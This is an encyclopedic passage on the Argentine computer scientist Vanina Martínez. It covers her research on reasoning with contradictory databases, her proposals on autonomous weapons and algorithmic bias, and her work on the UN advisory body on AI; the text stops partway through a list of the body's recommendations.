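# Vanina Martínez on AI governance, from Argentina to the United Nations advisory body

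## Career and research on reasoning with contradictory information

María Vanina Martínez Posse is an Argentine computer scientist who studies how programs can draw useful conclusions from contradictory data. She works in Barcelona at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute of the Spanish National Research Council (IIIA-CSIC). She has also worked on AI governance, which means making rules for how people build and use artificial intelligence, through public proposals in Argentina and, in 2023 and 2024, as a member of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI. She publishes her technical papers as Maria Vanina Martinez.

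According to Martínez's *Curriculum Vitae* (2016), she earned her first degree in 2005 at the Universidad Nacional del Sur in Bahía Blanca, with a thesis on how software agents negotiate by argument. She completed a doctorate at the University of Maryland in 2011 under the computer scientist V.S. Subrahmanian, then held a postdoctoral post at Oxford from October 2011 to July 2014. That August she returned to Bahía Blanca as a researcher at CONICET, Argentina's national research council, and she later taught at the University of Buenos Aires.

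Martínez probably joined IIIA-CSIC, in Spain, in 2023 and gained tenure somewhat later, but the sources conflict. A biography in *Responsible by Design* (2025), published by HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, describes her as a tenured scientist at the institute since 2023. But the United Nations page *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, which cannot predate the body's formation in October 2023, lists her as the holder of a Spanish research fellowship, the Ramón y Cajal. Her institute page, *Maria Vanina Martinez*, now lists her as a tenured scientist in the department of Logic and Reasoning.

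In 2018, the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* put Martínez on its biennial list of ten AI researchers to watch. Its editors and advisers chose the ten for reputation, impact, expert endorsement and diversity (IEEE Computer Society, *IEEE Intelligent Systems Magazine's "AI's 10 To Watch" Honors Artificial Intelligence Leaders*, 2018). The announcement credits Martínez with ways of personalizing the integration of inconsistent and incomplete knowledge bases. The science committee of the lower house of Argentina's Congress merged two deputies' drafts about the listing and, on 4 September 2018, recommended that the Chamber pass a resolution welcoming it (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, *Orden del Día Nº 461*, 2018). Martínez received an engineering award from Argentina's national academy of sciences in 2021 and a Konex Award in 2023.

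### Contradictions and repairs

A knowledge base is a store of facts and rules from which a program draws conclusions. Contradictions arise easily in one. As Martinez (2011), in *Personalizable Knowledge Integration*, points out, two sources can each be consistent alone and still contradict each other once somebody merges them. Take a payroll with three records and the rule that each person has exactly one salary:

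| Record | Name | Salary | Year entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Ana | 50,000 | 2022 |
| A2 | Ana | 60,000 | 2024 |
| B | Bruno | 40,000 | 2023 |

In classical logic, the contradiction about Ana's salary also affects conclusions that have nothing to do with her. Record A2 puts her salary at 60,000. It follows that either Ana earns 60,000 or Bruno is the president of Argentina, because an "or" statement is true if at least one half of it is. But A1 and the one-salary rule together imply that Ana does not earn 60,000, so Bruno must be the president. The same steps would prove any other sentence. *Querying and Repairing Inconsistent Prioritized Knowledge Bases* (Bienvenu and Bourgaux, 2020) therefore states that an inconsistent knowledge base entails every yes-or-no query. Ordinary database software avoids this only because it does not reason from the rule, so a clerk who asks for Ana's salary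 gets both rows and has to notice the contradiction unaided.

Deleting records restores consistency, and database theorists try to delete no more than they must. A *repair* is a largest possible part of an inconsistent knowledge base that contains no contradiction. "Largest" means that nobody could put back a deleted record without bringing a contradiction back with it. The payroll has two repairs:

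- R1 = {A1, B}, in which Ana earns 50,000 and Bruno 40,000
- R2 = {A2, B}, in which Ana earns 60,000 and Bruno 40,000

The set {A1} alone is consistent but is not a repair, since Bruno's record conflicts with nothing and can go back in.

A *consistent answer* is one that holds in every repair. "Ana earns over 45,000" holds in both R1 and R2, so it is certain. Her exact salary is not certain, because "Ana earns 50,000" holds only in R1 and "Ana earns 60,000" holds only in R2, but Bruno's exact salary is. This certainty is relative to the records, so a consistent answer can still be false. If both of Ana's records are wrong and she really earns 30,000, "over 45,000" is still a consistent answer, because every repair keeps one of the two records.

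A more cautious method reasons only from the records that all repairs share, which here means B. It keeps Bruno's salary but loses the conclusion "Ana earns over 45,000", because neither of the records that support it belongs to every repair. This loss can be worth accepting because, for the simple rule languages that Bienvenu and Bourgaux study, reasoning from the shared records stays manageable as the data grow, while checking every repair can become intractable.

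The number of repairs doubles with each employee who has two conflicting records. A repair keeps exactly one record from each pair, and the choices are independent, so twenty such employees give 2^20 = 1,048,576 repairs, and thirty give more than a billion. A program doesn't need to list them all. Ana's two records are enough to decide whether she earns over 45,000, and much of the research on consistent answers is about finding shortcuts like this, such as rewriting a question so that an ordinary database can answer it directly.

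Preferences between records are another way to resolve contradictions. Suppose the payroll office trusts the newest record. A2 dates from 2024 and A1 from 2022, so A2 takes priority. Swapping A1 for A2 in R1 gives a set that is still consistent and is better by the office's rule, so only R2 is left and 60,000 becomes the certain answer. Applied to all twenty pairs, the rule cuts a million repairs to one, if the two records in each pair have different dates. Real rankings are often less complete. Bienvenu and Bourgaux find that priorities generally make query answering harder, since a program must work out which repairs are best as well as what follows from them.

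### Letting users choose the policy

In her thesis, Martínez objects that nearly all earlier methods assumed one correct way of resolving a conflict and built it into the database. She argues that the engineer who writes database software does not know how a health ministry collected its epidemiological data, or what consequences a wrong decision would have for the official who relies on them. With Francesco Parisi, Andrea Pugliese, Gerardo Simari and Subrahmanian, she developed an alternative, published in journal form as *Policy-based inconsistency management in relational databases* (2014). It lets users choose an *inconsistency management policy*, a function that takes a table containing conflicts and returns a new table.

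The thesis illustrates the idea with six ways of treating an employee whose reported salaries differ. For Ana they come out like this:

- A loan officer, who loses money by overestimating her income, takes 50,000.
- A tax assessor takes 60,000.
- Someone who just wants an estimate takes the average, 55,000.
- Someone who trusts the source of A2 three times as much as the source of A1 takes a weighted mean, (50,000 + 3 × 60,000) / 4 = 57,500.
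- Someone with no present need of the figure leaves both records alone until the facts are clear.
- Someone who considers both records contaminated discards them.

Only the loan officer and the tax assessor end up with a repair, because an average appears in neither record, leaving both records keeps the contradiction, and discarding both deletes more than consistency requires. According to Martínez, earlier methods could handle the choice of the lowest or highest figure but not the other four. Leaving a contradiction in place can be useful. She gives the example of taxpayer records, where an inconsistency may be evidence of fraud.

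A function must satisfy four axioms to count as a policy. A row involved in no conflict, such as Bruno's, must stay as it is. Any new row must derive from a row that was in conflict and keep that row's values in the columns that appear in no rule. Neither the number of conflicts nor the number of rows may increase.

Within those limits the thesis defines three families of policy. *Tuple-based* policies keep some of the conflicting rows, or tuples, and delete the rest. *Value-based* policies keep all the rows but may overwrite one salary with another from the same conflicting group. *Interval-based* policies may replace a salary with any figure between the lowest and the highest in the group. The difference matters once a table has more columns. If A1 also holds Ana's only recorded address, a tuple-based version of "trust the newest record" deletes the address along with the old salary, while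 a value-based version changes the salary in A1 to 60,000 and keeps the address.

When a table has several rules, the order in which conflicts are resolved can change the result. Suppose each person must also have a single tax bracket, that A1 gives Ana bracket 15 and A2 bracket 20, and that the office prefers the highest salary but the lowest bracket. Resolving salaries first keeps A2 and leaves no bracket conflict, while resolving brackets first keeps A1, so Ana's recorded salary depends on the order. Martínez's cautious remedy is to accept only the rows that remain under every permitted order. She also proves that checking this is coNP-complete, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in the worst case, although it becomes easy when the number of columns has a fixed limit.

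Users may also have many policies whose conditions and preferences conflict. Martínez and Hunter addressed this problem in their 2009 paper *Incorporating Classical Logic Argumentation into Policy-based Inconsistency Management in Relational Databases*, using formal argumentation to select the policies that suit a given case.

The approach gives power to the person who uses the data, who is usually not the person the data describe. From the same two records, a bank can offer Ana a smaller loan and a tax office can send her a larger bill. Martínez acknowledges that neither the bank manager nor the tax officer in her example is trying to find out the true salary. The axioms permit this because they restrict how far a policy may alter a table, but do not require the choice to be fair to Ana or anyone to justify it. Still, an auditor can read an explicit policy, unlike a clerk's habit of picking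 the top row.

### Contradictions that pass through rules

At Oxford, Martínez moved from single tables to ontologies, which are sets of general rules about a domain and can make records conflict indirectly. Suppose one rule is that every auditor is a member of staff, and another is that no member of staff is an external supplier. The records "Ana is an auditor" and "Ana is an external supplier" contradict each other only because of these two rules. Repairs still work in this setting. They keep the rules fixed and delete records until no contradiction remains.

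Most of these papers use Datalog±, a family of rule languages that can express statements such as "every employee has some manager" even when the data do not name the manager. Martínez wrote *Inconsistency Handling in Datalog± Ontologies* (2012) and *Complexity of Inconsistency-Tolerant Query Answering in Datalog±* (2013) with Thomas Lukasiewicz and Gerardo Simari.

An example from Bienvenu and Bourgaux shows what ontologies add to the salary case. Their records conflict over whether an animal is a boa, a rattlesnake or a mammal. In one version of the method, each preferred repair makes it either a boa or a rattlesnake. Neither species is certain, but the ontology contains the rules that boas and rattlesnakes are snakes, so "it is a snake" follows from every preferred repair, much as "over 45,000" followed from both of Ana's salaries.

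Holding the rules fixed assumes that somebody has already debugged them. Martínez, Cristhian Deagustini, Marcelo Falappa and Guillermo Simari examined faults in the rules themselves in *On the Influence of Incoherence in Inconsistency-tolerant Semantics for Datalog+/–* (2015). The four had published a paper in 2014 on handling inconsistent ontologies through argumentation.

### The payroll as a set of arguments

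An argumentation framework specifies a set of arguments and which of them attack which others. It is used to work out which arguments can be accepted together. Phan Minh Dung introduced the abstract form in 1995. If one argument attacks another, accepting the first is a reason to reject the second. In the payroll, each record becomes an argument. A1 and A2 attack each other because the rule allows Ana only one salary, while B neither attacks nor is attacked.

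Mahmood, Hecher and Ngonga Ngomo (2024) give the standard definitions in *Dung's Argumentation Framework*. A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks another. It *defends* an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is *admissible*, and an admissible set is *preferred* if no larger admissible set contains it. {A1} is admissible because A2 attacks A1 but A1 attacks A2 in return. Adding B gives {A1, B}, and A2 can't be added because the set would no longer be conflict-free. Starting from A2 instead gives {A2, B}. These are the only two preferred sets, and they are the same as the two repairs.

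The *grounded* set is the more sceptical choice. It contains the arguments that nothing attacks, plus any arguments those defend, and so on until there is nothing new to add. In the payroll example, only B is unattacked. B attacks nothing, so it cannot defend A1 against A2 or A2 against A1. The grounded set is therefore {B}, and Bruno's salary is the only fact accepted.

Adding the rule about the newest record gives A2 priority over A1, so A1's attack on A2 fails, while A2's attack on A1 stands. No attack on A2 now succeeds, so the grounded set grows to {A2, B}, which is also the only preferred set.

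| Method | Records accepted | "Ana earns over 45,000" | "Ana earns 60,000" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred sets | A1 and B, or A2 and B | Certain | Not certain |
| Grounded set | B | Not certain | Not certain |
| Either, trusting the newest record | A2 and B | Certain | Certain |

Mahmood, Virtema and colleagues, drawing in part on Bienvenu and Bourgaux, explain in *Inconsistent Databases and Argumentation Frameworks with Collective Attacks* (2026) that the match between repairs and preferred sets holds for every rule of the "one salary per person" type. Rules that several records break only in combination need a richer framework, in which a group of arguments can attack jointly. The link also has practical uses. Bienvenu and Bourgaux define a "grounded repair", modelled on the grounded set, that a program can compute in polynomial time once it has the data and the conflicts, even where finding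 the best repairs is intractable.

Attacks can also help explain a result. Suppose Ana asks why the office has her at 60,000. The framework shows that record A2 gives that figure, record A1 conflicts with it, and A1 is rejected because it is older. She can see what would change the outcome, such as a newer record or a different rule about which records to trust. If there is no such rule, the framework shows why the office cannot give her an exact figure, since A1 and A2 attack each other and nothing breaks the tie. Mahmood, Virtema and colleagues count this as an advantage of the translation, because ignoring what each record contains and looking only at how records relate makes it clearer why a record is in or out of a repair. This argument is plausible given the form of the framework, but their theorems do not show whether someone in Ana's position would find the attacks easy to follow.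 That would have to be tested in experiments with people.

The explanation starts from the records and does not cover how they were produced. That is acceptable when A2 is a figure a payroll clerk copied from a contract, because Ana can ask for the contract. It is much less acceptable if A2 came from a program trained to read scanned payslips, or from a statistical model that estimates salaries from job titles and postcodes. The attacks would still correctly show why A2 prevailed over A1, but not why the model produced 60,000, which examples it learned from, or whether it errs more often for people like Ana. Martínez's later proposals in Argentina deal partly with opaque algorithms of this kind.

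Martínez had noted part of the difficulty in 2011, observing that many integrated databases rely on automatically extracted data and that the extraction is approximate at best. A user can respond by giving the extracting program a low reliability weight, as in the weighted mean above. The weight indicates how far to trust the figure but not where it came from, and it can fail badly when errors are systematic. If the office installed a faulty payslip reader in 2024, every record from that year may be wrong in the same direction. Applying the rule "trust the newest record" will then select the wrong figure each time, even though the explanation for the choice is valid.

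## Proposals on autonomous weapons, bias and science policy in Argentina

In Argentina, Martínez took public positions on both military AI and opaque algorithms in civilian life. She and Ricardo Rodríguez, a fellow computer scientist at the University of Buenos Aires, wrote the essay *La I.A., la nueva carrera armamentista y el rol de los científicos* for the Latin American disarmament network SEHLAC. They argue that researchers who develop AI have a duty to warn society about its use in weapons, and fear that scientists will otherwise repeat the mistake they made with atomic energy. The essay is undated, but they finished it no earlier than June 2018, because it lists the AI principles that Google published that month.

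Thousands of AI researchers had already backed an open letter against lethal autonomous weapons at a 2015 conference in Buenos Aires that Rodríguez co-chaired. In 2017 the heads of 116 companies sent the UN a similar letter, and more than 3,000 Google employees later asked the company to abandon Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage.

### A ban before the weapons exist

Martínez and Rodríguez define a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Selecting includes searching for, identifying and locating a target, and attacking includes any use of force against it. Guided missiles and remotely piloted drones fall outside the definition because a person makes every decision to attack. The definition does not depend on the type of weapon, since engineers could in principle add autonomy to any conventional weapon. Martínez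 and Rodríguez give the hypothetical example of a driverless car full of explosives.

They also attach a more demanding idea of autonomy to this definition. In their account, an autonomous system looks after itself, is free of outside control, and learns from changing circumstances. A lethal one would also have to coordinate several tasks to reach its goal. The two descriptions do not cover the same machines. A gun turret that fires at anything warm and moving selects and attacks targets without human help, but it learns nothing and performs a single task.

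Martínez and Rodríguez concede that autonomy is very hard to define exactly. They warn that insisting on a definition before prohibiting anything leads to inaction, even though it seems sensible. Stop Killer Robots had acknowledged in *Robots Asesinos* (2016) that no universal definition existed. In a later bulletin, it complained about the study papers for the first formal UN meeting of government experts. The papers invited states to consider, for instance, whether autonomous systems are better seen as physical robots or as virtual machines, a question diplomats could debate for a week without deciding which systems soldiers may activate.

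States could avoid the problem by regulating the human role and leaving autonomy undefined. María Pía Devoto, who hosted the campaign's meeting in Buenos Aires in February 2020, took this approach in an interview in Notife's *Buenos Aires* (2020). She accepted some autonomy in weapons as long as people kept "meaningful" control over critical functions. States would then have to agree on what makes control meaningful, since an operator with two seconds to veto each of a hundred strikes has only nominal control.

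Martínez and Rodríguez want to act early to avoid repeating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep nuclear weapons because they had tested them before the treaty existed, while all other members promise never to acquire any. If governments wait until a few armies own lethal autonomous weapons, those armies can demand the right to keep them and ask everyone else to abstain. A ban agreed before anyone has the weapons would avoid this problem. Devoto's precedent was the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which is closer in that governments adopted it as a preventive measure. But a laser built to blind people has few other uses, while software that helps a drone find a person could also help a rescue team.

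The essay contains eight proposals. Those on weapons are a ban on development and an international non-development treaty, which would reserve AI for peaceful purposes and set up a UN agency to enforce the rules. (In 2024 the Advisory Body, with Martínez as a member, stopped short of recommending a UN agency for AI.) The rest concern AI in general:

- ethical codes for any device that uses it
- criteria for binding and non-binding law
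- interdisciplinary research on its social effects
- forums where scientists meet philosophers, economists and legislators
- ethics teaching for future developers
- a social-impact assessment before a new AI product goes on sale

Google's principles already addressed some of these issues, but Martínez and Rodríguez did not think society should leave them to companies' goodwill.

The nuclear comparison is weakest on enforcement. Inspectors can look for enrichment plants, and seismographs register test explosions. A lethal autonomous weapon may differ from a remotely piloted one only in its software, and Martínez pointed out in 2020 that freely available code lets people develop such systems without large investments. An inspector who approves a drone cannot know what software its owner will install later. Martínez and Rodríguez assign enforcement to the agency without explaining how it would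 detect a violation. This weakens the proposal for an agency more than it weakens the proposed ban, since the ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors either.

In *A inteligência artificial aplicada à robótica nos conflitos armados*, Adriana Porcelli, a researcher at Argentina's National University of Luján, finds no international consensus on the concepts or rules for autonomous weapons and rejects a preventive ban. Human Rights Watch (2016) also noted the divergent views but supported a preventive ban. The disagreement is partly about the consequences of delay. Waiting for consensus is reasonable if the technology does not advance in the meantime, but Martínez and Rodríguez assumed that it would.

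### How soon the weapons came

The paper said that science could not yet produce lethal autonomous weapons but probably would in the coming decades, whereas the 2015 letter it cites had said years. By February 2020, Martínez had moved closer to the letter's view. She told the news agency Télam, in an interview that Notife carried, that the weapons did not exist but that people "could already" make them with the available money and computing power. Two years later, in a book chapter for the Chamber of Deputies, she said that autonomous weapons existed and were making life-and-death decisions.

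The evidence supports the shorter forecast, at least for weapons that meet the simpler definition. The campaign already counted a fixed South Korean robot that could identify, track and shoot at intruders as a precursor. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made drone, had been used in Libya. The panel said that operators had programmed such weapons to attack without a data link, but it did not establish that one had killed anybody in that mode. It is much less clear whether any army has the adaptable, self-directed machine that the essay's more demanding definition describes, but if states waited for that machine before agreeing on a treaty, they would be too late to address the weapons that armies can already build.

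Martínez's concern about autonomous weapons was that they run on software, which attackers can hack and programmers can get wrong. Such errors matter more in a weapon than in a payroll program, where a wrong salary can be corrected the following month. She never thought the danger depended on great intelligence. In the Télam interview, she dismissed as science fiction the idea that machines would become conscious and pursue their own goals, and said it would never happen.

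Diplomacy has moved more slowly than the technology. The Spanish magazine La Marea (2018) described that year's UN conference as the first at which members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had to state official positions on autonomous weapons. By early 2020, thirty countries, including Argentina, had called for a ban. In November 2023, the Convention's members instructed a group of government experts to draw up elements of an international instrument, but did not decide whether it would be binding. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

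Any binding rules will therefore arrive long after the first reports of autonomous weapons in combat, and governments can no longer ban the weapons before they exist. The warning drawn from the nuclear treaty still applies, because some states now have investments in these weapons to protect in the negotiations.

HCSS lists *Responsible by Design*, its 2025 guidance report on military AI, on its profile of Martínez, but does not say whether she wrote, advised on or reviewed any part of it. The listing is therefore not enough to attribute the report's recommendations to her.

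### Left-handers, prisoners and black boxes

Martínez and Rodríguez end their essay by reporting that some scientists consider killer robots a less urgent problem than the "black box" systems organizations already use for everyday civilian decisions. Outsiders cannot follow how these systems work. Martínez and Rodríguez largely agree, and call bias and opacity two of the most urgent limitations of current AI. They add that many of the people who run these systems lack the training to supply unbiased data.

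Their main example of biased data is a 1991 study in which the psychologists Diane Halpern and Stanley Coren asked the relatives of 987 dead people whether the deceased had been left-handed or right-handed. The left-handers had died nine years younger on average. Martínez and Rodríguez note that if the difference were real, being left-handed would be as dangerous as smoking 120 cigarettes a day. They say that the sample later proved to be biased, but do not explain how.

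The likeliest explanation is a change in upbringing. In the early twentieth century, parents and teachers made many left-handed children use their right hands. Few old people in 1991 therefore counted as left-handed, while younger people had mostly kept the hand they were born to use. Suppose that in some town 200 people die at 50 and 800 die at 80, and that handedness has no effect on anyone's health. Left-handers make up 12% of the younger generation and 3% of the older one:

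| Age at death | All deaths | Left-handers | Right-handers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 24 | 176 |
| 80 | 800 | 24 | 776 |
| Average age at death | 74 | 65 | 74.5 |

Half of the dead left-handers belong to the younger generation, against fewer than a fifth of the right-handers. This difference alone produces a gap of more than nine years. An insurer who relied on that gap would charge left-handers more for life insurance, although left-handers and right-handers aged 50 in this town are exactly as likely to die.

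The records in the table can all be accurate, and none contradicts another, so the repair methods from Martínez's research would have nothing to correct. More data of the same kind, even a million deaths, would only give a more precise measure of the same gap. Comparing people of the same age solves the problem. Marcel Salive and colleagues did this in a 1993 study that followed older residents of East Boston, and found no higher death rate among left-handed people.

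The essay's other example is meant to show that people are biased too. It reports that judges are far more likely to grant parole just after lunch than just before. It places this finding in the United States, but the study it links to, by Shai Danziger and colleagues (2011), examined parole boards in Israel. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard soon disputed the finding, pointing out that the boards did not hear cases in random order and that prisoners without lawyers, who win less often, tended to come last before a break. Danziger's team replied that the pattern remained after they took legal representation into account. It is still unclear how much of the pattern comes from hunger. The critics' objection, like the one about left-handers, is that the groups being compared may have differed from the start.

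Martínez and Rodríguez acknowledge that hunger does not affect an algorithm's decisions. But they object that American courts use black-box systems built on historical data, which reproduce any biases in that data. A program trained on the disputed parole rulings might learn to deny parole to prisoners without a lawyer, regardless of the time of day.

They think publishing the algorithm or its training data would not solve opacity, because many of these tools have too many parameters for anyone to examine thoroughly. They prefer systems that justify their own decisions, which is close to the explanation by argument in Martínez's technical work. These justifications would help a prisoner or a customer contest a decision, as long as the stated reasons are the ones that produced it. They would not remove bias, however, since an insurer's program could accurately report that a woman pays more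 because she is left-handed and left-handers in the insurer's records died younger, and her premium would still be wrong.

### Testing AI like medicines

By 2022 Martínez also held institutional roles from which she could argue for policy changes. *Inteligencia artificial y política* (Lazzarini, Quilici et al., 2022), a book from the Chamber of Deputies' training institute, lists her as coordinator of the Data Science and AI Programme at the Fundación Sadosky and as a member, since 2020, of the science ministry's national ethics committee. The foundation links computing research with industry to promote Argentina's development, according to *Debates globales en Inteligencia Artificial y el rol de Argentina* (Porta, Scasserra and Sforzin, 2023).

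It is unclear when Martínez took up the post, but she had probably left by the end of 2023. In the interview that December, the economist Sofía Scasserra spoke of her as someone who "worked" at the foundation. In *Diez preguntas frecuentes y urgentes sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (about 2024), Gómez, Martínez López and colleagues name Victoria Dumas as the programme's director. Since 2023 Fundación Sadosky has offered advanced training in data science and AI to professionals who can already program, according to its *Programa academico Analisis de Datos y Aprendizaje Automatico* (2026).

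Martínez's chapter in the Chamber's book, which the editors compiled from interviews, is the best guide to what she herself wanted from the Argentine state, because the weapons essay has two authors and *Desmitificando la Inteligencia Artificial*, a 2021 Academy of Sciences text she also signed, has nine.

Martínez first proposes a chain of "translators" between scientists and politicians, because the two groups use words so differently. She cites the UN's disarmament research institute as a model. In database research, her own field, a "consistent" answer can be false, but a legislator would probably take the term to mean a reliable one. Translators need solid technical training as well as experience in politics, and she complains that people now call themselves data scientists after a course of two or three months.

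She also wants public officials to stop treating technology as neutral. She says officials who want to work with data typically don't know which laws apply or that they need to question a computer's output, and that Argentina had no comprehensive plan for digital literacy. This matters more because the state is generally the largest producer and holder of data in Latin America, as Carolina Aguerre notes in the same book. Martínez traces bias to designers as well as to data. She describes the typical designer of AI products as a white man of 35 to 40 in the northern hemisphere, who assumes users will behave as he imagined.

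Martínez said Argentina had worthwhile initiatives, but that they ran in isolation from one another. Her example was a draft reform of the personal data law, for which the responsible agency spent six months consulting universities, companies and civil groups. The agency based its draft on general principles that could still apply as technology changed. She approved of this but found the work "a bit frantic", with no long-term effort behind it. She also warned that international bodies such as the Inter-American Development Bank bring their own agendas along with their expertise. She thought Argentina should decide for itself which sectors to develop.

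Her most concrete proposal is that certain AI systems should pass rigorous tests and inspections before they reach the market, as medicines do. These are systems that automate processes society believes humans should control, and she sees the state as the only body able to take charge of the testing. This proposal is a stricter version of the social-impact assessment in the weapons essay.

Martínez's chapter describes a driverless car that fails to brake because somebody has put a small sticker of a toaster on a stop sign. She argues that a responsible person who does not recognize something stops, whereas these systems "don't know that they don't know". The example seems to combine two experiments from the late 2010s. In one, a toaster-like sticker made a program mistake a banana for a toaster, and in the other, researchers altered stop signs. Both teams designed their images to deceive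 the program, so an ordinary sticker is much less likely to cause the failure than Martínez suggests. The case for testing still holds, since examiners would need to try deliberate attacks as well as ordinary road signs.

For the car, she proposes combining learning from data with knowledge that people write down in advance, so that the system can weigh alternatives when something looks odd. A rule that a red octagon at a junction is probably a stop sign, even if someone has stuck something on it, would give the program a reason to slow down. The approach is close to her own research, but it depends on programmers foreseeing the kind of oddity the car will meet.

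The comparison with medicines is limited because a pill keeps its composition after approval, while a company can quickly change an AI system. A system that works for one population can also fail for another. A regulator would have to decide which updates require a new test and whether results from abroad are good enough for users in Argentina. Martínez does not say which agency should do this or how safe a system must be to pass.

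She asks which programs the testing scheme should cover. A robot vacuum cleaner would have looked intelligent before people got used to it, and much ordinary software automates decisions without anyone calling it AI. The definition must be broad enough to catch harmful systems but not so broad that it burdens simple programs. In the weapons essay, she had argued that a problem of definition should not delay a ban. A testing scheme is harder to run without a definition, because companies need to know whether their products require approval.

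Martínez wanted scientists to clear up myths about AI for politicians, but scientists can also be wrong. She advised leaving artificial general intelligence out of the political debate because "that is not what we are building", although OpenAI had declared it the company's goal in its 2018 charter.

None of this had become law when Martínez left for Spain. In December 2023 Scasserra told Porta and colleagues that Argentina still had no AI law that addressed risks or provided for auditing algorithms. Ministries had set up a joint working group on AI that year, but a new government was about to take office, and Scasserra did not know whether the group would continue.

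## The UN advisory body and the place of the Global South

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, formed the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, three years after he first proposed it. In the UN press release *El Secretario General de las Naciones Unidas crea el "Órgano Asesor"*, he said that AI could let developing economies skip obsolete technologies and directly help the people who need it most. Most of those economies are in the Global South, the less wealthy countries of Latin America, Africa and much of Asia, which have had less say in global rules.

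*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, includes the body's terms of reference in an annex. Members had to deliver a first report by 31 December 2023, about two months after they started, and a second by 31 August 2024. The second could include detailed plans for a new international AI agency. The body could only advise, and it had to respect the "prerogatives" of governments and industry. Donors paid for its small secretariat.

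### Thirty-nine people, not thirty-nine countries

Guterres chose 38 members and a member secretary, drawing on government nominations and a public call. About 1,800 people applied, according to Portal Político's *La ONU da primer paso en la gobernanza universal de la IA*. Vanguardia's *ONU crea Consejo Consultivo sobre Inteligencia Artificial* reported that the body had 20 women and 19 men from 33 countries. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalization and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. Executives from Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony also sat on the body.

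Martínez was one of three members from Latin America, along with Estela Aranha, an adviser to Brazil's justice minister, and Jimena Viveros, a legal adviser at Mexico's Supreme Court. Craig Ramlal, an engineer at the University of the West Indies, came from the Caribbean. The four made up about 10% of the body. Latin America and the Caribbean have 17% of the UN's member states and about 8% of the world's people, so the region was underrepresented by number of countries but not by population.

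Members did not always work in the country they were listed under. The United Nations listed Martínez under Argentina and Manyika under Zimbabwe, although she worked at a Spanish institute and he worked at Google.

Scasserra described Martínez's role differently in a December 2023 interview with Porta and colleagues. She said that the UN had selected 34 experts from 34 countries for the expert committee of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation, and that Martínez would represent Argentina. But the body was separate from the negotiations on the Compact, and its 39 members served in a personal capacity. Argentina may well have nominated Martínez, since Scasserra recalled that the government had put specialists forward, but nominees did not speak for their governments or take instructions from them. Martínez's seat did not depend on whether the Argentine government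 that took office on 10 December 2023 agreed with her.

The same rule limits what readers can infer about Martínez's opinions from the final report. The advisory body's members describe the report as a majority consensus and say that nobody had to endorse every point.

### The 118 countries left out

The members' central complaint is that a few countries make most of the international rules on AI. To show this, the Advisory Body counted the countries that had taken part in none of seven non-UN initiatives: the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention, declarations by the Global Partnership on AI and the G7, and the statements from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul.

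| Regional group | Countries | In none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |
| Total | 193 | 118 | 61% |

Only the seven G7 members had joined all seven initiatives, and no other country could have, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement. The count of 118 does not have this problem, but it leaves out regional agreements and UN instruments such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. It therefore measures exclusion from groups that wealthy countries mostly lead, not from all rule-making. It may also overstate the influence of the countries that did take part, since a government counts as included even if it only endorsed a text written by others.

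Argentina, Brazil and Mexico all belong to the G20, so none of the three Latin American members came from the 25 excluded countries in their region. Ramlal, who works in Trinidad and Tobago, probably came from one of them.

The members found a similar imbalance in computing power. None of the world's 100 largest high-performance computing clusters was in a developing country. They called this only a rough indicator, because most such clusters lack the chips that advanced AI needs.

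### Seven recommendations

The first recommendation is an international scientific panel, modelled partly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Unpaid experts would publish a yearly report on what AI can do, what risks it poses and what remains uncertain. They would also write quarterly digests on uses such as health and farming, and special reports when new dangers appeared. A government without its own AI laboratory would then not have to rely only on the claims of the companies selling to it.

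The second recommendation was a policy dialogue in which governments would discuss the panel's findings. It would meet twice a year alongside existing UN meetings, with one session focused more on opportunities and the other more on risks. Governments would present their national approaches, and companies and civil society would then contribute. States could also voluntarily report serious AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies.

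The third proposal is an exchange for technical standards. Standards bodies have no agreed definitions of "fairness", "safety" or "transparency", so two products can both be certified as fair after passing different tests. The exchange would keep a register of definitions and standards, debate their quality and point out where new ones are needed.

The next three recommendations are about resources. A team in Bolivia that wants to build a program to advise farmers in Quechua, for example, might have agronomists and some programmers but little computing power and few recordings of the language.

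- A *capacity development network* of UN-affiliated centres would give the team trainers, computing time and a controlled setting in which to test the program. The network would also train public officials, whose lack of preparation Martínez had criticized in Argentina.
- A *global fund for AI* would pay for some of this, using money and donated computing time from governments and companies. Users might pay modest fees towards running costs.
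- A *global AI data framework* would supply model contracts and common rules on the origin of training data. Quechua speakers could place their recordings in a data trust, whose trustees would let the team use them on terms the speakers had set.

The fund's purpose is to "put a floor under the AI divide", and the members had small and medium-sized models in mind. It would not put Bolivia in competition with the largest AI companies. The members knew of one company in the Global South that had spent $70 million on a three-month training run, a sum that could quickly exhaust what they call a "relatively modest fund". The data framework would not create new legal rights. If a company had already copied the Quechua recordings without permission, the speakers would still depend on national law.

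The seventh recommendation is for a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, reporting to the Secretary-General. The office would support the other six recommendations and borrow staff from existing UN agencies where it could.

### Why the body did not propose an agency

The members considered an international AI agency but decided not to recommend one for the time being. After consultations, they concluded that nobody had yet made the case for a body with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organization.

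They did outline what an agency might do later. It could set safety standards, investigate incidents, check that states were meeting their obligations and coordinate the response to an emergency. The Advisory Body suggested three developments that might justify creating it:

- the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain
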